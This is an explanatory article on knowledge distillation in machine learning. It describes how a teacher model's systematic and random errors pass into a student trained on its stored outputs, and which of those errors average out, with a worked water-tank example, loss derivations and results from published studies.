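# How a teacher model's errors pass into a student trained on its outputs

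## What is teacher-guided offline learning, and how can a teacher be wrong?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the offline version, a developer runs the teacher on a collection of tasks, stores its outputs, and trains the student on them. The stored outputs replace the human-written answers used in ordinary supervised training, and the procedure does not require them to be correct.

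Distillation was originally meant to make models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) started with ensembles of neural networks that cost too much to serve to many users, and transferred most of their performance gain to a single network. Reducing size and cost is still the usual reason for distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives access as another reason, since a developer who cannot see inside a closed commercial model can still train on its behaviour. A teacher that writes out its reasoning also provides ready-made reasoning data.

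The practice is very common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article based on the laboratories' technical reports, lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models whose developers used distillation in post-training, the stage after initial training on bulk text. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, calls it an industry standard in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He also quotes court proceedings in which Elon Musk conceded that his company xAI had "partly" distilled from OpenAI.

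### Training on the teacher's text

A tank holds 3 cubic metres of water. A pump removes 40 litres a minute while a tap adds 10. Asked how long the tank will take to empty, a language model might write: "3 cubic metres is 3,000 litres. The volume changes by 10 − 40 = −30 litres a minute. 3,000 / 30 = 100 minutes."

The model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far, and outputs one token. The problem plus the text so far is the *state*, and the full sequence is the *trajectory*, or trace.

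The simplest way to distil is to store the teacher's trace and train the student to predict it one token at a time. The loss is cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t of the stored trace, and π is the student's probability for it. The loss falls as the student puts more probability on the stored tokens, including "300" if the first line of the trace has "300 litres".

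Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this kind of training for machine translation. They had a large network translate the whole training set, kept its highest-scoring translation of each sentence, and trained a smaller network on those translations with the ordinary loss. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They also found that, for German and English, a stored translation accounted for about 1.3% of the teacher's output probability on average. A stored text is therefore only one of many the teacher could have produced, and it doesn't show which others were nearly as probable.

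### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A developer with access to the teacher's internals can store its output probabilities as well as its text. Hinton and colleagues trained their students on the teacher's whole probability distribution, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For a photograph of a car, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far higher one than it gives "carrot".

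"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on handwritten digits, while a smaller network trained by itself made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, which are the probabilities the large network gave to each digit. In another test, every 3 was removed from the student's training data. After a single bias value was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, so it must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to 3 on images of other digits. Such probabilities can also pass on the teacher's mistakes.

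To match two distributions one needs a measure of how far apart they are, and the usual choice is KL divergence. It comes in two directions. With p for the teacher's probabilities at some state and π for the student's:

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a)]

Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / p(a)]

Suppose that only two tokens can follow "3 cubic metres is", namely "3,000" and "300", and that the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Three possible students then incur these losses, in natural logarithms:

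| Student's probability on "3,000" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.071 |

The student in the bottom row is better at unit conversion than its teacher, but both losses penalise it for that because neither formula contains the correct answer. If the teacher's probabilities were swapped, both losses would be lowest for a student that writes "300" nine times in ten.

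Minimising forward KL is closely related to training on text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. The student cannot change that entropy, so minimising either the cross-entropy or the forward KL also minimises the other.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for neglecting anything the teacher might write, so a small student spreads its probability widely. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that it may then put probability on tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Reverse KL penalises a student less for dropping the teacher's minority options (0.071 against 0.144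 in the table), but the student's output is less varied.

If the developer has correct labels, the loss can include them. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second term that rewarded the correct label, generally with a much lower weight than the term for the soft targets. But developers often turn to a teacher because there are no labels.

### The same idea in robotics

Robotics researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as ordinary supervised prediction, in which the learner uses logged trajectories of an expert to learn to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. Engineers have used this kind of imitation for self-driving cars and helicopter flight. Language-model distillation is the same method with the same logarithmic loss, except that the text so far replaces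 a car's camera view and the next token replaces the steering command.

Foster and colleagues state that their expert can be any policy, including a suboptimal one. They score the learner by its regret, J(expert) − J(learner), where J is the expected total reward. A perfect clone of a bad driver therefore has zero regret, which suggests the general result that good imitation reproduces the teacher's behavior, including its faults.

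### Who writes the trajectory, and when

Two facts separate the set-ups that matter here: which model writes the trajectories, and at what point the developer consults the teacher.

| Set-up | Who writes the trajectories | When the developer consults the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | The teacher | Once, before training |
| On-policy distillation | The current student, again and again | Throughout training |
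| Offline on-policy distillation | A frozen early copy of the student | Once, before training |

In offline distillation, the stored data may contain only the teacher's text or its probabilities as well. Computing the probabilities in advance moves part of the work into preparation, but the teacher must still process the whole corpus, as *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) notes for machine translation.

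On-policy distillation addresses a gap in that arrangement. A student working alone reaches states that the teacher's solutions never pass through. Once the student has written "300 litres", a stored solution that reads "3,000" doesn't show it how to continue. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the student write its own solutions during training and had the teacher supply probabilities at every token. Their basic version used forward KL, while *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives reverse KL as the standard form.

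Many implementations use only the probability of the token that the student actually wrote. The training signal at that token is then

A = log p(a) − log π(a)

and training raises the token's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. If the student wrote "300" with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, then A is about −1.6, and training makes "300" less likely.

The teacher has to keep running throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) avoided this by running the teacher in advance. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's text, froze a copy, had the copy write one set of solutions, and stored the teacher's log-probability for every token in them. The student then trained using only this stored data. For a student with 8 billion parameters, this took 30 GPU hours instead of 120, with comparable results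 in mathematics and coding. The method worked reliably only when the same teacher supplied both the fine-tuning text and the log-probabilities.

Song and Zheng distinguish "off-policy", which describes where the trajectories come from, from "offline", which means learning from a fixed collection. The stored solutions in Lightning OPD were on-policy when the frozen copy wrote them, but they become more off-policy as the student changes. The teacher's scores also stay fixed, so an unreliable score can affect the student's training again on every pass through the data.

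How much a developer stores per token also matters. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* that one stored score constrains the probability of only one token. That determines the whole distribution in the two-token vocabulary above, but it leaves V − 2 degrees of freedom in a vocabulary of V tokens, so the student can match the target for "300" without moving the probability it takes from "300" to "3,000". They propose storing the probabilities of a short list of likely tokens, plus the combined probability of the rest.

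### Four kinds of teacher error

The tank problem can go wrong in several ways, and they behave differently in training. The teachers below are invented.

Some teacher errors are systematic. For example, one teacher always converts a cubic metre to 100 litres, so it writes "3 cubic metres is 300 litres" and reaches 10 minutes. Sampling it repeatedly and looking for agreement would make this wrong answer look more trustworthy.

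*Unstable errors.* Another teacher does the conversion correctly but sometimes drops the minus sign on the pump's rate, computes 10 + 40 = 50 litres a minute, and answers 60 minutes. Most of its samples give the correct answer of 100 minutes. If a developer stores one sample per problem, whether the mistake gets into the training set depends on chance.

A third teacher makes *errors confined to one domain*. It handles every problem with constant rates, but is then asked how long a full, straight-sided 3,000-litre tank takes to empty through a hole in the bottom if the water starts flowing out at 30 litres a minute. The flow slows as the level drops, so the tank takes 200 minutes to empty in the standard idealised model. The teacher divides 3,000 by 30 as before and answers 100. This fault would barely lower its score on a test made up mostly of constant-rate problems. The category overlaps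 with the previous two because it describes where a mistake occurs, not whether it recurs when the question is repeated. This teacher's mistake is systematic within problems about draining tanks.

It is not unusual for a teacher to be stronger in some domains than in others. According to Hugging Face, the teachers in several of this year's pipelines are no larger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each trained further in a single domain, such as mathematics or code. Such a pipeline depends on sending each problem to the right specialist.

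*Errors caused by a bad partial solution.* The last teacher can solve the tank problem. But the student has already written the wrong conversion "3 cubic metres is 300 litres", and later "300 / 30 =", and the teacher has to supply probabilities for the next token. It gives "10" nearly all the probability, which is correct arithmetic but leads the student to the wrong answer. A better target would favour going back to correct the conversion.

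This matters most when the student writes the trajectories, although a teacher's own earlier mistake can also mislead it. Song and Zheng cite a study of mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher's accuracy at completing the student's partial solutions fell as they got longer. That accuracy is the teacher's *recoverability*, and it can be low even when the teacher scores well on fresh problems.

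### Verifiers and filtering

The losses are calculated the same way whether the teacher's output is right or wrong, so any check has to come from outside. A *verifier* is an outside source of truth, such as a reference answer, a unit test for code, or a proof checker. *Filtering* means discarding the training examples that fail the check, which usually covers only the final answer. If the reference answer is 100 minutes, filtering removes the traces that end in 10 and 60. Most advice and essays have no verifier, so they can't be filtered this way.

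Checking only the final answer is a coarse test of a teacher. Ai and colleagues have the teacher answer each training problem once and split the problems by whether that answer passes. In their set-up the student writes the stored trajectories separately, so some of the teacher's probabilities along them may still be useful when the teacher's own answer fails. For example, a teacher that gets the conversion wrong can still give good targets for the division. If the teacher's answers vary between attempts, a problem may also end up in either group by chance.

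A trace that ends in a passing result can also contain bad steps. Luo and colleagues describe a coding agent, a model that edits and tests software, which has to adapt a program to a new version of a library. The agent first replaces an outdated function everywhere. It then runs the full test suite and finds that the change has broken something else, so it undoes the change, writes a narrower fix, and passes every test. A filter that checks only the final result keeps this trace. Unless the developer edits the trace first, next-token training gives the tokens of the bad patch the same weight as the tokens of the repair.

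## Why does a student learn its teacher's mistakes, and which of them average out?

### The loss is lowest for a perfect copy

In the two-token example above, both KL losses were zero for the student that matched its teacher exactly. The same holds for any teacher and any vocabulary. Because log z is never larger than z − 1,

−KL(p ‖ π) = Σₐ p(a) log [π(a) / p(a)] ≤ Σₐ p(a) [π(a) / p(a) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

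KL divergence therefore cannot be negative, and it equals zero only when π(a) = p(a) for every token. Swapping p and π gives the proof for reverse KL. The loss for training on stored text, averaged over many samples from the teacher, is forward KL plus a constant, so it is also lowest when π = p.

The correct answer plays no part in this proof, so it holds just as well for a teacher that prefers "300".

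*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which the teacher supplies the exact probability of every class in a classification task. It proves that a sufficiently flexible student has the lowest loss when it reproduces those probabilities. The gradient, which determines how training changes the student, is then zero on every example. The same algebra applies if the probabilities are wrong, so a student that has copied a mistaken teacher perfectly also has a zero gradient on every example, and more training on the same data does not correct the mistakes.

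A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that the student is learning the right thing. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Stable but Wrong* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In problems that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, they multiplied the final answer by 1.25 and added a line to the worked solution showing the multiplication. The other problems kept their correct answers. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on the corrupted type of problem fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 training steps and later settled at about 6%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 77% to about 70%. These errors followed a fixed rule, and real teachers' errors are rarely so regular, but the experiment shows that a student can adopt a consistent mistake almost completely while its training loss falls.

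### Two worlds with the same data

Changing the loss does not solve the problem if the training method uses only the teacher's outputs. If people used the word "litre" for a volume ten times as large, the teacher that always writes "3 cubic metres is 300 litres" would be right, and the tank would empty in 10 minutes. Its stored traces would be the same, character for character, so no loss computed from them alone can distinguish the mistaken teacher from the correct one.

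A training method turns stored data, perhaps with some random numbers, into a student. If every possible data set D is as likely in one world as in another, then so is every possible student. Whatever the student learns about litres is wrong in at least one of the two worlds. A larger data set doesn't help, because the additional traces also have the same probabilities in both.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a version of this argument for yes/no labels. In one instance of its construction, the true label for a certain kind of input is "yes" two-thirds of the time in one world and one-third of the time in another. In the first world, the labeller records a quarter of the true yeses as "no". In the second, the labeller records a quarter of the true noes as "yes". The records are half "yes" and half "no" in both worlds, so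 no number of them can show which world they came from.

Im and Grigas prove that for any method there is a case where its expected error rate exceeds the best achievable rate by at least ρ/16, where ρ is a cap on the sum of the labeller's two error rates. Here ρ is 0.5, so the excess is at least about 3 percentage points. This bound is small, but it is the same for a thousand labels as for a billion, and it applies even when the labeller is right at least three-quarters of the time.

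Zhang and colleagues built pairs of such worlds for a program that searches for the best point in an artificial five-dimensional landscape. They selected 19 runs in which the program, working from a limited set of measurements, wrongly ranked a broad region A above a narrow region B. For each run, they made a twin landscape where every past measurement was identical but A really was better. The program ranked A first in all 38 landscapes, which was correct only in the 19 twins.

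The same difficulty arises when researchers mine old papers for data. If most papers misread a unit convention in the same way, the wrong value becomes the consensus. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out that no purely statistical detector can then separate it from the truth. Finding the error requires knowledge of physics or a record of where each value came from.

### What can break the tie

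Extra information helps only if it would be different in the two worlds. The student may already have some from earlier training. A language model trained on thousands of ordinary pages about volume before distillation initially gives "3,000" a high probability, and a short distillation run may preserve part of that. This protection depends on stopping early, because the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. The student in the GSM8K experiment could solve two-thirds of the percentage problems before distillation, but it had lost that ability after 1,000 steps.

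Correct labels are more dependable, but they need enough weight. For cross-entropy, Morad and colleagues show that adding a loss on the labels to a loss on the teacher's probabilities amounts to training on a weighted average of the two. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, and the label has weight w. The student's target for the correct answer is then

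w + 0.1 (1 − w)

At w = 0.2, the target for the correct answer is 0.28, so the student still gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The correct answer becomes more likely only when w exceeds 4/9, about 0.44. Hinton and colleagues generally gave labels a much lower weight than soft targets, which is sensible with a good teacher but wouldn't be enough here. *PCoreSet* (2025) derives a more general version of this result for students of models that handle both images and text. Adding labels shifts the student's predictions away from the teacher's biased ones, but the predictions stay within regions that depend on that bias.

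A verifier can break the tie without supplying a full solution, because it only has to reject "10 minutes". *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to voting by giving more weight to answers that pass an external check, which can overturn the most popular answer. An environment can also reject wrong answers without an answer key, because a faulty program crashes and a real tank still has water in it after ten minutes.

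The outside evidence also has to cover the area where the teacher is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave their search program up to ten true measurements at random locations, none of the 19 wrong rankings changed. One measurement near region B corrected 13 of them, and five measurements there corrected all 19. The researchers knew in advance where the mistake was, but a developer with an unreliable teacher usually doesn't.

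### Splitting the error in a linear model

The two-worlds argument is weaker for unstable errors, because they show up in the data as disagreements among the teacher's responses. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) worked out how much of each kind of error reaches the student in the simple case where teacher and student are both linear regressions.

Each input is a list of features x. The truth is xᵀθ\*, where θ\* is a list of weights. The teacher has different weights, θ_T, and adds random noise ε to each response, with mean zero and variance σ_T². The student fits the stored responses by least squares. If X holds all the training inputs, the student's weights come out as

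θ_S = θ_T + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

which is the teacher's weights plus a weighted sum of the teacher's noise. The true weights θ\* do not appear. Suppose the developer now tests the student against measured values xᵀθ\* + η, where η is measurement noise with variance σ_η². The student's error on one test input is

xᵀ(θ_T − θ\*) + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε − η

The two noises are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish when one squares this and takes the average. What remains is

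expected squared error = mean of [xᵀ(θ_T − θ\*)]² + σ_T² × mean of xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x + σ_η²

The first term is the teacher's squared systematic error, which reaches the student in full. The middle term comes from the teacher's unstable errors. If the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, it is approximately σ_T² × d/m for d features and m training examples. The last term is noise in the test, which no student can remove.

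With 10 features, a squared systematic error of 0.09 and a teacher variance of 1, the figures are:

| Training inputs | Responses averaged per input | Systematic term | Variance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0901 |

A hundred times as much data removes almost all of the variance term but lowers the sum by only a tenth. Averaging k responses to each input divides the variance term by k and leaves the 0.09 unchanged, so four responses cut the variance term to a quarter. The second row needs 4,000 teacher responses. One response to each of 4,000 different inputs would give the same variance term, 0.0025, so in this model averaging is useful mainly when inputs are scarce.

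Cui and Pei also propose blending the teacher's estimate with the student's own, giving more weight to whichever varies less. This is the best way to reduce variance, but it can make the estimate worse when the teacher's error is systematic. A teacher that always wrongly answers "300 litres" has no variance, so it would get all the weight.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove in *Residual-as-Teacher* that even in a family of models more flexible than straight lines, a student that simply matches a biased teacher can keep a constant error at any sample size. Social scientists who use language models to label texts also face both errors that average out and errors that don't. Systematic error can mislead them even in large samples, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

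Cui and Pei tested the variance part of the analysis on a standard data set of 506 Boston house prices. They raised the variance of the teacher's noise from zero to twice the variance of the prices and trained 1,000 students at each level. Disagreement among linear students grew roughly in proportion to the teacher's variance. It grew faster among small neural networks, and both kinds of student became steadily less accurate. Even two teacher responses per house worked much better than one.

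In the linear model, the student can average out noise even though it gets only one response to each input, because the same ten weights have to fit all 1,000 examples. Averaging across similar problems can therefore remove mistakes that asking the teacher the same question again would never reveal. If a teacher misreads one oddly worded tank problem the same way every time but solves hundreds of similar ones correctly, the student will probably learn the usual method. A network large enough to memorise each answer separately is less protected from such mistakes. Morad and colleagues note that a model which fits individual labels best has often overfitted and does not generalise.

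### Answers that are either right or wrong

Averaging also works only if the errors cancel. The noise in the linear model is as likely to be too high as too low, but a dropped minus sign always shifts the tank answer in the same direction. If a teacher answers 100 minutes four times in five and 60 minutes otherwise, the mean is 92 minutes, which is wrong, and taking more samples doesn't correct it. The most common answer, 100 minutes, is right. For questions like this, the useful distinction is whether the teacher's most likely answer is correct.

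If a teacher answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, a student that matches its probabilities and samples from them is also right 60% of the time. If the student instead always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time. But if the teacher is right only 40% of the time, a student that always gives its most likely answer is wrong every time. The student is trained the same way in both cases, and the different results depend only on whether the teacher is right more than half the time.

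Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general form of the favourable case. Let η be the true probability of "yes" for some input, and suppose that the labeller flips the label with probability f, whatever the true label is. The recorded probability of "yes" then satisfies

recorded probability − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

As long as f is below one half, both sides have the same sign as η − ½, so the most likely label stays correct. At f = 0.4 the distance from one half shrinks to a fifth of its true size, and the student needs more data to detect it. At f = 0.6 the sign reverses. This guarantee doesn't cover the labellers in Im and Grigas, because they made mistakes in one direction only, with a flip rate that depended on the true label.

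The 60% has to hold for each question, or at least for each group of questions that the student treats alike. Another teacher could score 60% on a test by always getting six in ten questions right and always getting the other four wrong. Its student would also score 60%, however it chose its answers. The two teachers can't be told apart by their overall accuracy, even though the first one's student gets a perfect score.

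When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can be the most common even if it makes up less than half of the teacher's samples, as long as the wrong ones are scattered. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares small language models trained on mathematics containing two kinds of error. When the errors were random, the models preferred the correct solution in 74.5% of test pairs. When the errors all followed one coherent rule, the models preferred it in 47.2%, which is close to chance. Both data sets had the same number of corrupted steps, so the amount of error doesn't explain the gap. The scattering may explain it, because random errors are spread across many wrong answers, while a coherent rule concentrates them on one.

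Taking a vote among the teacher's samples before training has the same limits. For two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the chance that a vote among m independent samples goes against the teacher's likeliest answer:

chance ≤ exp(−2m (r − ½)²)

where r is the probability that one sample is correct. With r = 0.6 and 300 samples, the vote picks the wrong answer at most 0.25% of the time. With r = 0.4 the bound is identical, but now it limits the chance of the *right* answer winning. More samples only make the wrong label more certain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so voting fails most often on the questions where a developer most needs help.

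When a model is its own teacher, repeating the procedure makes its errors worse, because training on a wrong majority answer makes that answer more common in the next round of samples. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes five runs in which a model trained on its own consensus answers to equivalent versions of each question. Its accuracy on kinds of problem kept out of training fell by 8.4 to 27.2 points, depending on the run and the method of answering. Where the original majority was wrong, the model tended to give the wrong answer more consistently after training. Earlier researchers had reported gains on nine benchmarks from the same recipe, so consensus training can work, but it needs a majority that is usually right to begin with.

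Favourable conditions also explain why some students beat their teachers. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a student can do this when its only teacher is correct apart from random errors and the student sticks closely to its most likely answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that with several teachers, their errors must be uncorrelated for this to happen.

### One response per prompt

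Two developers who each ask the unstable teacher about the tank once might store different answers, "100 minutes" and "60 minutes". If each student learns its stored answer thoroughly, both become confident, and the teacher's uncertainty appears only as disagreement between them.

Cui and Pei found both halves of this pattern in language models, though not quite for the same reason. They trained ten copies of DistilGPT2, a small model, on a GPT-2 teacher's single answer to each of a set of biomedical questions. The students' answers covered a noticeably narrower range than the teacher's. When the students all started from the same weights, making the teacher's sampling more random did not make them differ more from one another, but small changes to the starting weights did. Most of the disagreement between these students therefore seems to have come from their starting weights.

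The narrowing is less settled than the paper's summary suggests. In another of its experiments, 20 students shared the same stored answers and starting weights, and their outputs varied slightly *more* than the teacher's. However, some of the paper's strongest evidence for overconfidence is in a result that Cui and Pei set aside. They trained a simple classifier to predict types of forest, then trained a student on the teacher's top choice for each example. The two were almost equally accurate, at 71.75% and 71.69%, but the student was much more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, was 0.41, against the teacher's 0.80. On the examples each model got wrong, the average was 0.49 for the student and 0.88 for the teacher. Cui and Pei call the differences insignificant because the spreads of the two models' values overlap, but with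 10,000 test examples, the averages can differ significantly even when the spreads overlap.

Storing the teacher's full probabilities avoids this loss, since they match the frequencies an unlimited number of samples would give. But they are useful only if they are reasonably accurate. Morad and colleagues show that training converges less well as the probabilities get noisier, until the probabilities are no better than ordinary labels.

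If only text is available, the developer can store several responses to each prompt. Cui and Pei scored their language-model students by how closely their answers matched reference answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Students trained on one response averaged 0.319. Training on five raised this to 0.353, and the paper's averaging method reached 0.365. The paper also aimed to reduce disagreement between students, but the variance between their scores did not fall (0.015 with one response, 0.017 with five). The experiment used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to modern models.

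Cui and Pei also report that using several teacher responses per prompt reduces "systematic noise", by which they mean variability in the student's answers, not the teacher's systematic errors. They measured how much a student's answers to the same prompt differed from one another, then subtracted the figure for a student trained directly on correct answers. With one teacher response per prompt, the result was 0.678 − 0.505 = 0.173, and averaging five responses reduced it to 0.136. A student that answered every tank problem with the same wrong conversion, in the same words, would have no variability, so it would score better on this measure than any student in the experiment.

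## Why do fixed sets of trajectories make teacher errors more costly?

A student that sees enough of the teacher's work can average out unstable errors, but a fixed set of trajectories makes this harder for two unrelated reasons. First, one early mistake in a long trajectory can spoil everything after it, so most of the stored steps teach the student nothing useful, even if the student trains on them only once. Second, developers often train on the stored data many times, which repeats the same mistakes on every pass, however short the trajectories are.

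### An older worry about long tasks

Well before anyone distilled a large language model, robotics researchers worried about errors building up over long tasks, but they had in mind a perfect teacher and a student that copies it imperfectly. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a student that picks the wrong action in a small fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The student can make its first mistake at any of a task's T steps. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, such as on the grass beside a racetrack, where the data doesn't show it what to do, and it can get every remaining step wrong. With T chances of ε, each leading to up to T mistakes, the average number of mistakes is at most T²ε. If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that bound is 10 mistakes per task, whereas a student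 that recovered at once from each mistake would average 0.1. On some tasks, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the length.

Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains on everything, and repeats. The number of mistakes is now roughly uTε, where ε is measured in the learner's own states and u is the most mistakes that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get the car back on the road in a few steps, u is small and the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T. If it can't, u may be as large as T, in which case DAgger brings no improvement. The recoverability of a language-model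 teacher is the same idea, expressed as an accuracy. DAgger beat earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. On-policy distillation works on the same principle.

### With a clean teacher, longer tasks need no more data

Foster and colleagues later showed that plain imitation of stored trajectories, with the usual logarithmic loss, can avoid the quadratic penalty. The number of trajectories needed can stay the same however long they are.

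The argument is short if the teacher is deterministic and the student comes from a list of N candidates, one of which is identical to the teacher. Take a candidate that would depart from the teacher somewhere in a fraction ε of tasks. Each stored trace then has a probability ε of containing a token that this candidate would never have written, and one such token gives it an infinite loss. The candidate survives n traces with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), so the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most

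N e^(−εn)

With a million candidates and ε = 0.01, about 1,840 traces bring this down to 1%, whether each trace has ten steps or ten thousand. A longer trace has more steps where the student can go wrong, but also more steps that can reveal a bad candidate.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. As they lengthened the tasks, the student's shortfall stayed level for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. Small language models showed roughly the same pattern, though less clearly. The result requires that the student can represent the teacher exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward does not grow with the length of the task. It also covers only how well the student matches the teacher, including the teacher's faults.

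### What noise does to a long trace

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep most of this set-up and change the yardstick. In their model there is a good policy p\*, but the student only ever sees a corrupted version of it:

p_η(a | s) = (1 − η) p\*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

At each step, the teacher follows the good policy with probability 1 − η, and with probability η it draws its action from another distribution ν. The student is meant to match p\*.

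For a deterministic p\* and tasks of H steps, they prove that the number of stored traces needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of up to

(1 − η)^−(H+2)

compared with a clean teacher. They even allow the developer to know η and ν exactly and to correct for them in training. The factor comes out as follows:

| Chance of noise per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
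| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 24,000 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ |

A noise rate of 1% does little harm over 100 steps but severe harm over 1,000, because the effect depends roughly on η × H, the average number of noisy steps in a trace. The factor is modest while this average stays around one and becomes very large when it reaches ten.

A matching lower bound shows that no training method can improve on this upper bound using stored traces alone. The construction resembles a corridor of 1,000 doors. Two possible teachers open the first 999 doors in the same way and differ only at the last. Any noise before the last door sends the walker into a dead end, where both teachers behave identically. At η = 0.01, only about one stored trace in 23,000 reaches the last door, and the others can't help tell the two teachers apart.

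Apart from the small "+2", the factor is one divided by the share of traces that contain no noise. If every noisy step is fatal, as in the corridor, that share is also the teacher's success rate. A student then needs about 1.7 times as much data from a teacher that solves 60% of its tasks as from a perfect teacher, and about 20 times as much from one that solves 5%. The factor of 24,000 applies to a teacher that almost never finishes a task correctly, and few developers would choose to distil from it. The theorem therefore matters most for long jobs that even good teachers usually fail, such as agent tasks with thousands of steps.

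The corridor is also a worst case because its last door has nothing in common with the others. With real traces, a student can learn unit conversion from the correct early steps of one trace and use it at the end of another, so the steps before a trace's first mistake are usually useful for training, and later steps sometimes are too.

### Asking the teacher in the student's own states

In the stored trace, a noisy action is a bad label and also determines where the trace goes next. If the student instead walks the corridor itself and only asks the teacher for advice at each door, a noisy answer still spoils one label but doesn't affect the next state, because the student chooses which door to go through. Once the student has learned the first 999 doors, it reaches the last one every time and nearly always gets useful advice there.

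Sriraman and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Suppose the student, with the noise added to its outputs, predicts the noisy teacher's answers well in the states the student itself reaches. If p\* is deterministic, the student is then also close to the clean policy, and the noise loosens this guarantee by a factor of about (1 − η)^−2. At η = 0.01, the factor is 1.02 for a task of any length.

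To find such a student they propose an algorithm named NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It gives every candidate student a weight and repeats a simple cycle:

1. Run the weighted mixture of candidates on a task.
2. Ask the noisy teacher what it would do in each state along the way.
3. Raise the weights of the candidates that best predicted its answers, allowing for the noise.

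For any clean policy and any known noise, the number of rounds NAIL needs grows no faster than H². At 1,000 steps H² is a million, so this guarantee isn't obviously better than the offline one in the middle of the table. It becomes better as tasks get longer, because a square grows far more slowly than an exponential. NAILGUN, a variant for deterministic clean policies, needs a number of rounds that does not depend on task length.

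Offline on-policy distillation gets part of this benefit. The stored trajectories come from a frozen copy of the student, so the teacher's noise can't affect which states they contain. But the guarantee concerns the states that the final student reaches. As training moves the student away from the frozen copy, it will reach states that have no stored teacher outputs.

### When the noise is unknown

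All the theorems up to NAIL assume that the developer knows how the teacher is corrupted. In practice nobody does, and without that knowledge it may be impossible to recover the clean policy, even with unlimited queries.

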